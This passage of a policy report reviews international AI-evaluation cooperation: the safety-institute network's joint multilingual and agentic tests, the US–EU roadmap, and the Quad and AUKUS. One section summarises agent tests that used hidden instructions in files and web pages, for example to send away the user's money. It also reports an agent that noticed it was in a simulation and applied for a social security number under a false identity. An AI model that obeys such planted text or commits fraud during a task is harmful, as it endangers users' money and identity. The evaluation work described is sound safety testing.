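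On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Other languages mostly scored slightly below English, and results were weakest on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 points below the best-performing language.

The findings about the judge model matter more for future tests, because automatic grading makes testing in many languages affordable. The judge's grades differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In a typical disagreement, the tested model had given a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The response gave advice on keeping the root and storing the sample, and suggested consulting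 a lawyer. The judge accepted it because of the caution, but the human reviewer rejected it.

Vij and colleagues list several limits. The main results come from a single run in each language, few people checked each run, and the report does not identify which model got which score. Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute checked the Cantonese prompts against Canadian law, although its translators had written them for Hong Kong. One prompt tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request involved no infringement under Canadian law.

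In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents instead of chat. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on leaks and fraud, in which two models received 156 tasks in each language, along with simulated tools such as email and payments. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, for example to send away the user's money. A third kind was harmless but vague, such as a request to email someone when two contacts had the same name.

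One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%, far below the rates in the second exercise. Seah and colleagues cautiously interpreted this as a sign that agents are harder to make safe. The scoring rules are a further reason for caution. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and in the vague tasks it also failed if it couldn't use the tools. Failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at about 30% in English. A low pass rate can therefore reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, and a more capable agent could score better without being more careful. The agents also sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly.

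Judge models did worse here than in the second exercise. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were too lenient in most languages. For instance, if an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, human graders failed it for partly complying, but some judges passed it.

AISI led the part on hacking. It worked with Australia and the EU's AI Office to run two open models on public challenges, and each of the three changed different settings to see what affected the score. The models solved almost no extra challenges when they could produce 5 million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt instead of 2.5 million. In 13–40% of the challenges they failed, the models ran into faults in the test computers, so the scores may understate what they could do.

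The United States does not seem to have taken part in the second or third exercise. Vij and colleagues, Seah and colleagues, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, all name the same nine participants, without the United States. However, Japan AISI's announcement of the two reports, *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*, refers to ten countries, and Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* mentions "9 other members" in the previous exercise. But these are passing remarks that match the size of the whole Network, while the reports name each participant. American staff may have attended discussions. None of these publications explains the absence.

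### A new name and a set of guidelines

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* highlighted the dropped word. Britain became the Network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the work reasonably well, since the first two exercises had already measured maths scores and safeguards, but it no longer mentions safety, the stated reason for that work.

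UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out eight points on which the Network's members agreed, most of them ordinary good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report their uncertainty and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. They should also consider different languages and cultures, a subject the Network had by then worked on more than any other.

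The questions they left open are more revealing, because several concern what governments would want from such tests:

- whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a given ability could lead to real harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- which methods to publish, given that some could help people reproduce dangerous abilities
- how flexible a standard report template should be
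- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and controls, as opposed to the model alone

Members had taken up three of these by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI lists a paper from Singapore on testing whole systems, one from Canada on what to publish and one from INESIA on priorities. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as biological or hacking test questions. INESIA advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test would inform and what result would change it.

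The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first full guidance at the Seoul meeting. The guidance is for outside evaluators, such as firms that test models for businesses. Under the guidance, evaluators should use separate questions for adjusting a test and for the final score. As a starting point, they should do a trial run on two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70–80% of the rest and keep 20–30% unseen until the end. They should also check judge models against human verdicts, keep full records and look for cheating, such as models searching for the answers online.

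The guidance covers only existing, automatically graded tests, not how to build new ones or interpret results. It also leaves out safeguard testing and most of what is specific to agents, which were the subjects of the Network's second and third exercises. After spending most of 2025 learning how hard those areas were, the Network's members wrote their first common rules about an easier one. They plan to give particular attention to agents next.

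### What Britain and the United States say the Network is for

Britain and the United States describe the Network differently. The British government presents it as a way to build trust, so that people and businesses will adopt AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American institute takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating US interests there. NIST also says that its institute founded the Network and that the San Diego consensus reflects much of the institute's work.

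The Americans heavily shaped the network's July 2026 guidance, even though they seem to have missed two of the three joint tests. The guidance builds mainly on NIST's draft guidance on automated tests and takes its three design principles from it: comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled cost. For advice on reading test records, it refers readers to a joint paper by the British and American institutes. This is the clearest case of their bilateral work contributing to that of the larger group.

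The language about values is harder to connect with anything the Network has produced. Neither the eight points nor the guidance mentions authoritarian states, and a Chinese laboratory could follow every recommendation.

### Does this work refer to, substitute for or undercut wider forums?

The partnership with Inria scores low on every measure. Its announcement mentions the Bletchley summit and the upcoming French summit as background. The partnership can't count as a substitute for a wider forum because it has no finished work, and nothing in it conflicts with one.

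The Network has stronger ties to wider international forums. It grew out of a statement governments made at the Seoul summit, and its members timed their early tests to inform the Paris summit. At the launch they also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including reproducibility. According to the American fact sheet, these qualities come from Bletchley, Seoul, the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima Process. The 2026 guidance notes in a footnote that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires valid and reproducible tests.

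Nearly all of these references are by the Network to other bodies, and there is much less evidence of other bodies using the Network's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, used the second exercise's findings in an issue brief on jailbreaks across languages. Observers from the Network and from the AI working group of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional organisation, attended a testing event that IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes, but attendance does not show that ASEAN adopted anything. There is no clear case so far of an international standards body or a summit declaration adopting one of the Network's methods, though the guidance is only a few months old and standards bodies work slowly.

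The joint tests are a better example of substitution than the US–UK ones. Britain and the United States tested unreleased products, while the Network tested models that were already available, so secrecy was not an obstacle. The OECD or the UN could have organised similar tests if its members had paid for staff and computing, but neither did. A wider forum might have done parts of the work better, because the institutes tested Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu without China or India and relied on speakers in other countries. As a result, Cantonese prompts written for Hong Kong came under Canadian copyright law.

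There is little evidence that the Network undercuts wider international forums. Its reports and guidance are public, and membership did not stop France from backing the Paris declaration. The one warning sign is that the United States, a leading member, describes the Network as a means to "counter authoritarian influence", which would make it awkward for China to join. If the United States used the Network's methods as a reason to keep testing off the UN's agenda, that would undercut a wider forum, but it has not publicly done so.

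## The US–EU roadmap on trustworthy AI

The United States and the EU both belong to the Network, but they began working together on AI well before it existed, in the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). This forum for ministers and European commissioners first met on 29 September 2021. In December 2022 the two sides used the TTC to publish the Joint Roadmap, a plan for common work on AI risks that mainly produced a list of definitions.

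### How the TTC worked

Three members of the American cabinet and two vice-presidents of the European Commission chaired the TTC's meetings. At the third, near Washington in December 2022, the chairs were Antony Blinken, Gina Raimondo and Katherine Tai for the United States, and Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis for the EU, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). Officials and outside experts did the detailed work in groups. Working Group 1, on technology standards, handled AI. The TTC dealt with many other subjects, including chip shortages, export controls, 6G and plugs for electric lorries.

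The 2022 statement and the roadmap were not binding. The covering note in the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) shows that the Commission used the EU's procedure for "non-binding instruments" when it asked member states to endorse them. The European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), a one-page record of a meeting with companies and campaigners, lists among the key points that the two sides kept full autonomy and that the TTC "will not produce standards".

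### What the roadmap planned

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) has three strands. By the TTC's sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the EU and U.S. had made much more progress on one strand than on the other two.

| Strand | Plan in December 2022 | Reported by April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Compare key terms in both sides' documents, then agree on common meanings | 65 terms in May 2023; 13 more, and 24 revisions, in April 2024 |
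| Standards and tools | Find international standards of common interest; build a public online hub of ways to measure trustworthiness | A survey of each side's part in standards work |
| Monitoring risks | Keep a running tracker of AI risks, using data on real incidents; develop compatible tests | An expert group and an intention to write a catalogue of risks |

The hub and the tracker would have been the most useful items for anyone building or testing an AI system. The part on AI in the Leuven statement, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), mentions neither.

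The roadmap's wording helps to explain this. Most of its activities are things the two sides "could" do, or "intend" or "expect" to do, and none has a date. A few short-term steps are precise enough to count as substantive commitments, such as setting up three expert groups with work plans. The two sides launched the groups within six months, but forming committees is among the easiest commitments for governments to keep.

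The roadmap refers to wider international bodies throughout. The two sides wrote that it would uphold their commitment to the OECD's AI principles. They planned to base the shared terms on work by the OECD and two international standards bodies, ISO and the engineers' association IEEE. They took their definition of a "tool" from the OECD and thought the hub could add to the OECD's efforts. They also aimed to set an example on standards by following the World Trade Organization's principles on technical barriers to trade, under which governments base their technical rules on international standards where they can.

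### Sixty-five terms, and forty-one left out

For the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, the experts compared a definition from an EU source with one from a US source, where both existed, and then agreed on a common version without using a single method.

| Term | EU source | American source | Common version (2023) |
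|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine-learning systems | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | The American entry, which is an ISO definition |
| Robustness | Technical soundness, plus due regard for the social setting | Keeping up performance in varied circumstances | Both, merged |
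| Trustworthy AI | Lawful, ethical and robust | A list of qualities, including secure, explainable and fair | Both, one after the other |

The last row shows how two bodies of experts can agree on a definition without settling a disagreement. The EU's idea of trustworthy AI includes lawfulness, which is missing from the American list, taken from a voluntary framework by NIST. The combined definition is longer than either original, but both sides can accept it without giving anything up.

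The experts chose terms they considered essential to a risk-based approach to AI, but left out any that lawmakers on either side were still defining, so as not to interfere. An annex lists 41 of these "pending" terms, including "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm", "incident" and "provider". The experts therefore did not define "risk" or "harm", although the roadmap had listed both as terms to work on.

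The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* came out at the Leuven meeting. The experts had asked for outside comments in autumn 2023 and received 34. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, which the experts took as "evidence of an emerging consensus". That reading is generous, because people also skip definitions they do not expect to use.

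Four of the 13 new terms came off the pending list, while "risk" and "harm" remained undefined. Of these four, the experts copied "deep fake" from the EU's AI Act, which was then nearly final, and took "AI system" from the OECD. The OECD defines it as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The AI Act's own definition is nearly identical. American federal law still used an older definition, from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in which the objectives are "human-defined", and agreement in the TTC did not amend that statute. The newer wording fits a language model better, because such a model picks up much of what it does from training data rather than from a goal that somebody wrote down.

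At least one government agency has used the list. NTIA, the American agency for telecommunications policy, cites the shared definition of accountability in its *Glossary of Terms*.

### Joint research and a planned dialogue

On 27 January 2023, the Commission and the US government signed a separate arrangement on research that uses AI for public purposes in five fields: extreme weather, emergency response, health, energy grids and agriculture. The modest first step was an internal catalogue of research results and resources that each side already had. Fourteen months later, the Leuven statement reported that joint working groups had made "substantial progress by defining critical milestones for deliverables" in extreme weather, energy and emergency response, meaning that they had agreed on what to produce and in what order. Work on health and agriculture was less advanced.

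At Leuven, the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute also committed to setting up a dialogue to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, risks and technological trends. Four days earlier, the American institute had become Britain's partner in a memorandum that included a commitment to at least one joint test. The Leuven text contains no test, timetable or product by which to judge the dialogue. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, was also preparing to enforce that law, and the American institute had no comparable role.

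### From Luleå to the G7

The TTC's most ambitious AI promise, a voluntary code of conduct, was made outside the roadmap. After the fourth meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, Vestager told reporters to expect a draft "within the next weeks". Companies could sign the code while lawmakers finished binding rules. The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) adds that she later said it might include watermarks and external audits. Blinken said the code would be open "to all like-minded countries", according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023).

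Five months later, on 30 October 2023, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. There is some support for the view that this was the Luleå code under another name.

The EU and US planned from the start to take their AI code of conduct to other governments. Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that the finished draft would go to G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal. According to Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT*, Vestager also hoped to bring in invited partners such as India and Indonesia. When the G7 code appeared, the European Commission wrote in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) that it had worked with G7 partners on the code since "first announcing its intention" to do so at the TTC meeting in Sweden.

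However, the G7 had already launched its Hiroshima Process on 19 May, twelve days before Luleå. The official text from Luleå, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), contains no code and no promise of one. The two sides said only that their work on generative AI would "complement" the Hiroshima Process. The weeks that Vestager spoke of also passed, and in late July an article published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, still described the code as upcoming. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines* reported that by 13 October the Commission was surveying companies and others about a draft, but it was the G7's, and G7 ministers had already approved it.

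The content of the G7 code doesn't settle whether it came from the TTC draft either. The code asks companies to test their models for risks, improve cybersecurity and use watermarks, according to Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). Watermarks were also on Vestager's list, but so many people were proposing them in 2023 that the overlap is weak evidence. The code may instead have drawn on the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading American AI companies in July 2023. Those commitments were built on the principles of safety, security and trust, and the G7 presented its code as a way to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". An American delegate had at least as much reason to bring the White House text to the G7 as an unfinished one from the TTC.

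The evidence supports the claim that two of the G7's participants, the US and the EU, publicly committed themselves to a voluntary code at Luleå and then pursued it in the larger group, but not that they wrote the code first and the G7 adopted it. Comparing a joint US–EU draft with the G7 code would settle the question, but the Commission's account does not mention such a draft. That account describes only the Commission's own efforts, in a statement meant to show the EU's influence.

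Even on the limited claim, the relation between the smaller forum and the larger one was unusually healthy. The United States and the EU accepted the G7's code rather than finishing their own and asking everyone else to sign it. At Leuven, they urged American and European companies to apply the G7 code.

### Why the two sides' laws stayed apart

The roadmap could not have merged American and European AI law, because it set aside the questions on which the two differ. It acknowledged that the two sides might disagree about who must assess risks, whether a company should be legally responsible for having a risk-management system, and how to balance regulation against voluntary measures. Those are most of the questions an AI law has to answer. The roadmap also stated that the planned hub of measurement methods "does not constrain or prejudge" what either side's regulators do.

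A company that sells software for ranking job applicants in Paris and Chicago might use the roadmap to adopt the same term for bias in both cities, and perhaps the same test to measure it. In Paris, the AI Act treats such software as high-risk and legally requires a risk-management system, once those provisions apply. The American counterpart in the roadmap is NIST's framework, which the appendix describes as voluntary and "not a compliance mechanism". A failed test would therefore create a legal problem in Paris, but not in Chicago as far as NIST's framework is concerned.

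Timing also limited the experts' work on shared terms. The EU was still writing its AI law, so they avoided the terms that mattered most to it. Once EU lawmakers had settled the definition of a term such as "deep fake", the experts could copy it but no longer influence it. The US had no general AI statute to align with.

Critics objected to the roadmap for nearly opposite reasons. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, called the TTC an important platform whose impact was "ultimately limited by its non-binding nature". *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that the roadmap might do too much. If officials in the TTC defined a concept such as bias too narrowly before legislators had finished their work, they could weaken protection against forms of discrimination that EU law already covers. The paper held that elected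 lawmakers should set such definitions.

The consumer objection was reasonable in early 2023, and the experts largely met it by leaving out the pending terms. The definitions they did publish on the subject were not especially narrow either. In the second edition, "bias" covers any differential treatment of groups, harmful or not. But that omission strengthened Jeanmaire's objection, because a list that leaves out every term under legislation can do little to align that legislation.

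Omaar's *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps* praised the roadmap as a practical path to cooperation. An article carried by CNAS praised its restraint, arguing that the two sides could lay a common foundation without encroaching on each other's rules. The experts who wrote the terms also argued that compatible definitions give companies more legal certainty and lower the cost of compliance. This is plausible for technical vocabulary, since a tester saves some time by knowing exactly what the other side means by "data poisoning". Companies would save more if one side's regulator accepted a test done for the other, but the roadmap contains no plan for this.

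Some evidence suggests that rules can be compatible without being the same. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, compared AI regulation across the G7 and found a high degree of interoperability. This supports the defenders' general case, but the comparison covers seven countries' rules and doesn't attribute the interoperability to the TTC in particular.

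### After Leuven

The Leuven meeting may have been the TTC's last at ministerial level, as it is the latest one in the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council Joint Statement*. With elections approaching on both sides, the chairs planned to spend the rest of 2024 asking businesses, unions and others about the forum's future.

The two sides next wrote at length about technology in their joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025, while settling a tariff dispute. They committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which are charges on online services for the traffic they send, and both sides ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The statement does not mention the AI Act, but it also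 does not define "unjustified", so an American negotiator could apply the word to almost any European digital rule.

In 2022 the two governments accepted that their regulations differed and tried to work around this with common terms and measurements. In their 2025 text, they discussed digital rules as possible obstacles to trade, and AI as something to sell. Britain's technology deal with the United States, signed a month later, has the same emphasis.

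In 2026 the firmest AI contact between the US and the EU is through the Network, and both were members when it completed its first guidance in July. Their testers can meet there, although the American institute seems not to have taken part in most of the joint tests. The ten-member Network also provides a venue for scientific exchange, which was the purpose of the dialogue planned at Leuven, and it does not depend on the TTC.

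### What the roadmap took from wider forums, and what it returned

The roadmap *refers to* wider forums more substantially than the US–UK memorandum or Britain's partnership with France. It relies on the OECD's wording to define "AI system" and on ISO's to define several other terms, including "safety", although nobody has a duty to follow the resulting terminology. Its opening tribute to the OECD principles could be deleted without changing anyone's task.

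Examples of the TTC contributing to wider forums are harder to find. The Leuven report does not mention the hub that was meant to add to the OECD's work. The best candidate is the G7 code, though the TTC probably gave it political backing more than text.

The roadmap probably did not substitute for work in wider forums. Its experts borrowed from an existing ISO standard on AI concepts and terminology, and the OECD was already working on both definitions and tools. The two sides might have done something that no larger body was doing by agreeing on tests that both would accept, but they did not get that far. The only binding commitments on AI that they may one day share come from a wider forum, the Council of Europe, whose convention the EU has ratified and the United States has only signed.

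Nothing in the roadmap undercut those bodies. The US and EU came closest to doing so at Luleå, with a code open to "like-minded" countries that could have competed with the one the G7 had just begun to discuss. At Leuven they also agreed to coordinate their contributions to the G7, the OECD, the G20, the Council of Europe and the UN. A fixed joint position would have left smaller members less room to bargain, but the two sides' list of definitions, which leaves out "risk", was not much of a basis for one.

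## The Quad's work on AI

The Quad consists of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. The US National Science Foundation's *AI-ENGAGE encourages collaboration on emerging technologies and agriculture* calls it a "diplomatic partnership". It has no founding treaty or secretariat and, like the US–EU council, works through meetings. The four countries first cooperated on relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, revived the group in 2017 and began holding leaders' summits in 2021. The group is unusual in AI because it includes India, which, unlike the other three members, does not belong to the Network of testing institutes.

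Most of the Quad's AI projects began at leaders' summits, but the leaders held no summits between September 2024 and November 2026. How those projects fared during that gap gives some idea of how much the group depends on its leaders.

### Principles on technology and on standards

The Quad's leaders first met in person on 24 September 2021, in Washington, and issued the *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (Biden, Morrison et al., 2021). The principles state that technology should respect privacy and free expression, and should not lead to unfair discrimination or serve "authoritarian surveillance and oppression". The leaders wanted suppliers to build in security from the start, and they invited all nations to support the principles. The document does not mention AI by name.

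These statements express values. Even where the leaders wrote that they were "committed to" something, such as reducing barriers to sharing research data, they did not specify how far or by when. The Hindu reported at the time that the four countries wanted to develop common standards for critical technologies, and that China was an important factor in the summit's results, although none of the statements mentioned it.

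The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), issued the same day, was slightly firmer. It said the Quad would set up a contact group on AI to work on technical standards and the research that precedes them. Outsiders could check whether the group existed, but the governments named no members, dates or products. In Tokyo in May 2022, the leaders said they expected to work together more closely in international standards bodies through a new International Standards Cooperation Network.

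At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the Quad issued a second set of principles, the *Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards*. In it, the Quad supported standards that are led by industry and agreed by consensus among all affected parties. It also endorsed the World Trade Organization's rules for developing international standards, as the US–EU roadmap had done five months earlier. AI appears once, in a line supporting "diverse and inclusive data sets". The principles are voluntary, and every other country was again welcome to adopt them.

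### Did the members act together in standards bodies?

In the technology passages of their 2024 declaration and their 2026 documents, the four governments report nothing that would be good evidence of joint action on AI, such as submitting a proposal together to a standards committee, coordinating a vote, or all backing the same candidate for office.

By 2026 the Quad members' plans for standards had moved from AI to other subjects. The Quad's *Factsheet* (2026), from the foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi that May, lists a project on standards for 6G telecommunications and a workshop on digital identity, which is meant to produce a "translation guide" between the members' systems. The joint statement by the ministers of the Quad (2026) adds a discussion between officials and outside experts on training people for standards work, but neither list includes AI standards.

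The four governments may still have coordinated on AI informally, since delegates can confer before a committee meets without leaving a public record. The Quad can also make some progress on standards when the subject is narrow enough. Jaishankar's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement* credits it with advancing cooperation on undersea cable standards over the previous year.

The Quad's principles may partly explain this. Under them, industry should lead and everyone affected should have a say, so four governments that agreed on a position beforehand and voted as a bloc would be doing roughly what they object to when others do it. They could still fund research or train engineers to attend the meetings, and the 2026 plan for a discussion on training fits that approach. But the effect of such help is hard to identify in a finished standard.

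### AI-ENGAGE

The Quad's most concrete AI project is about farming. Quad leaders endorsed joint research on agriculture at their 2023 summit, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). This led to AI-ENGAGE (Advancing Innovations for Empowering NextGen Agriculture), a partnership between JST, the US National Science Foundation, Australia's national science agency CSIRO and the Indian Council of Agricultural Research.

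At their summit in Wilmington, Delaware, in September 2024, the Quad leaders announced more than $7.5 million in "funding opportunities" for the programme and welcomed a memorandum that the four agencies had recently signed (Biden, Albanese and colleagues, *The Wilmington Declaration*, 2024). Researchers had until January 2025 to apply. Each team needed members from at least three of the four countries, and NSF's call for proposals gave priority to teams with members from all four.

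The agencies chose six projects, which CSIRO's *AI projects for future ready agriculture under Quad initiative* (2026) describes:

- drones and ground robots that look for early signs of disease in apple orchards (Purdue University)
- a phone app and chatbot that help farmers identify pests and crop diseases (Iowa State University)
- a camera system that estimates soybean yields and detects plants that have fallen over (Kansas State University)
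- a system for managing pests and nutrients in maize and rice (Missouri University of Science and Technology and the University of Tennessee)
- image-based tools for breeding better tomatoes, onions and strawberries (Cornell University)
- models that predict from a wheat plant's genes whether it is worth breeding (Washington State University)

NSF contributed about $2.4 million and its three partners $4 million, for a total of about $6.4 million, or a little over $1 million a project. This total is about 85% of the sum announced at Wilmington. The announcement was of a funding opportunity, which is money that researchers can apply for, and the agencies may not have found enough good proposals, so the shortfall is not necessarily a broken promise.

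Each agency pays only the researchers in its own country instead of contributing to a common fund, so the four governments don't have to agree on who controls the money. But a project could lose one country's team if that country's agency cut its budget.

All six projects meet the rule on team membership. NSF lists researchers from all four countries on the Cornell project, while CSIRO leaves out India. By either account, at least four of the six teams include all four countries.

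The agencies announced this research only in February 2026, and no results are available yet. In May the foreign ministers still described the farming tools in the future tense.

### Two years without a leaders' summit

After the Wilmington summit, the Prime Minister of India (2024) announced that India would host the next one in 2025, but it did not take place. Jaishankar attributes this mainly to differences between India and the United States over tariffs and over President Trump's dealings with Pakistan's military leaders. Nautiyal (2026) adds in an opinion article, *Trump tests the soul of the Quad*, that Trump wanted India to agree to a trade deal before he would visit. The United States had by then imposed a 25% tariff on Indian goods and a further 25% because India was buying Russian oil. As with Britain's technology deal, a trade dispute held up unrelated work.

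The foreign ministers continued to meet, and in Washington in July 2025 they launched an initiative on critical minerals, the metals and rare earths used in chips, batteries and weapons. In May 2026 they added a framework under which the Quad intends to coordinate investment in mining, processing and recycling (Quad, 2026).

The AI projects fared differently from one another:

| Project | What an outsider could check | Position in November 2026 |
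|---|---|---|
| Technology principles (2021) | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Contact group on AI standards (2021) | Whether it was set up | No published joint result; AI missing from the standards work planned in May 2026 |
| AI-ENGAGE (2023) | Money awarded and countries in each team | Six projects under way |
| BioExplore (2024), joint use of AI to study biological data from plants, animals and other non-human life | Whether it was launched | Missing from the outcomes announced in May and November 2026 |

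The leaders promoted both AI-ENGAGE and BioExplore at Wilmington, but the two were at different stages. The science agencies had already signed their memorandum on AI-ENGAGE, and they could call for proposals, judge them and pay the winners without another summit. The leaders said they "look forward to launching" BioExplore, but its research principles were still to come, and no summit followed Wilmington at which they could launch it.

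The US government changed in January 2025, four months after the Wilmington summit, and the new administration might have dropped BioExplore even if the leaders had met on schedule. Jaishankar also considers technology the weakest part of the Quad's agenda, for reasons largely unrelated to summits. The United States treats AI as a competition and wants little regulation, India cares more about using the technology, Japan builds on its industrial strengths, and Australia concentrates on niches such as quantum computing. In Jaishankar's view, Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains to which all four belong, has largely taken over their joint work in this field.

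Jaishankar and Nautiyal disagree about the Quad as a whole. Nautiyal, writing in June 2026, thought Trump's indifference had done it considerable damage. Jaishankar thought the group, once known for grand meetings and little substance, was now working harder on fewer subjects. Both accounts partly fit the Quad's record on AI, since the funded research went ahead but the leaders' newer plan and the work on standards faded from view.

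### The Manila summit

By October 2026 the summit was more than a year late, and officials were considering holding it alongside the South-East Asian leaders' meeting in the Philippines, according to Hindustan Times' *Quad exploring leaders’ meet on margins of Asean* (2026). The foreign ministers met first, in Atlanta on 31 October, for the third time that year according to IANS's *Quad ministers tout progress on supply chains, critical minerals in Atlanta* (2026). Supply chains and "economic coercion" were again the main subjects. Shalal's *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* (2026) reported that the ministers stopped short of naming China.

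They also made the Quad's largest AI pledge so far, which is meant to help countries across the Indo-Pacific get access to AI. *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026) gives the amount as $85 million, about thirteen times the value of the AI-ENGAGE awards.

Two weeks later, the US government denied a Politico report that the Quad was on "life support", according to The New Indian Express' *US rejects report of Quad on 'life support' under Trump* (2026). The leaders did meet in Manila on 17 November, with the United States as host. Hindustan Times' *US set to host Quad Leaders Summit in Manila next week* (2026) noted it would be their first summit since September 2024.

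In its press release from Manila, the Quad (2026) supported a "Super Intelligence Accelerator", which the ministers had announced in Atlanta. According to a footnote, "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence in the other three countries. The Accelerator is "intended to coordinate and fund" access to trusted AI, its deployment and technical help. The release doesn't give a funding amount, timetable or list of recipients, define "trusted", or mention AI safety or AI standards.

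Outsiders can partly check the $85 million promise by adding up what the governments eventually spend, but without a deadline it would be hard to show that the governments had missed it. The money may also not be new, since the Accelerator could draw on the budgets of existing agencies, as AI-ENGAGE did.

The foreign ministers announced the Quad's biggest AI project before the leaders met. This suggests the group can start new projects without a summit, though officials were already planning one and may have wanted an announcement ready for it.

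### AUKUS and its military trials

Australia, Britain and the United States formed AUKUS nine days before the Quad's Washington summit of 2021. AUKUS is a defence partnership, best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The Synergia Foundation's *A Flag-bearer in Tech?* contrasted the two groups early on, saying the Quad seemed to be recasting itself as a non-military counterweight to China.

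AUKUS also covers AI, and its three members have run joint trials of it. The first was in April 2023 at Upavon, in southern England. According to Britain's defence ministry, a swarm of drones and ground vehicles from the three countries used AI to find and track military targets. The teams exchanged AI models with one another and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. Later that year, in South Australia, they tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced plans to use shared algorithms on their P-8 patrol aircraft to analyse data from floating sensors that listen for submarines. The Quad plans an exercise with P-8s and similar aircraft in 2027, but announced no shared AI for it.

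AUKUS held a joint AI trial 19 months after its founding, while the Quad took 33 months to go from endorsing joint farm research to announcing the awards. The comparison is rough, because an open competition for grants is slower than an order to a military laboratory. Still, the three AUKUS countries had advantages that the Quad lacks. They had shared military secrets for decades, their defence laboratories already worked together, and their armed forces had an immediate use for the results. India is not part of those arrangements, so the Quad could not simply copy the trials.

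The firmer base probably matters more for the organisations it brings in than for its legal form. At Upavon, defence laboratories had staff, equipment and permission to share. AI-ENGAGE, the Quad project that survived best, had similar support on a small scale from four agencies with their own budgets. The governments never named a comparable organisation behind the AI standards group.

AUKUS is hard to judge because nearly everything public about its trials comes from the defence ministries that ran them, and they released no scores or failure rates. The institutes that tested Claude in 2024 disclosed far more about that commercial product than the AUKUS governments have about their drones.

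### The Quad beside the wider forums

The Quad *refers to* wider forums mainly through the trade rules it endorsed in its standards principles. Those principles are voluntary, so a member that ignored the rules would not break a commitment made in the Quad. OECD's *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (2025) records that a national contact point added the 2021 principles to a database of AI policies in July 2025. The database collects initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, so an entry does not show that the OECD used the principles.

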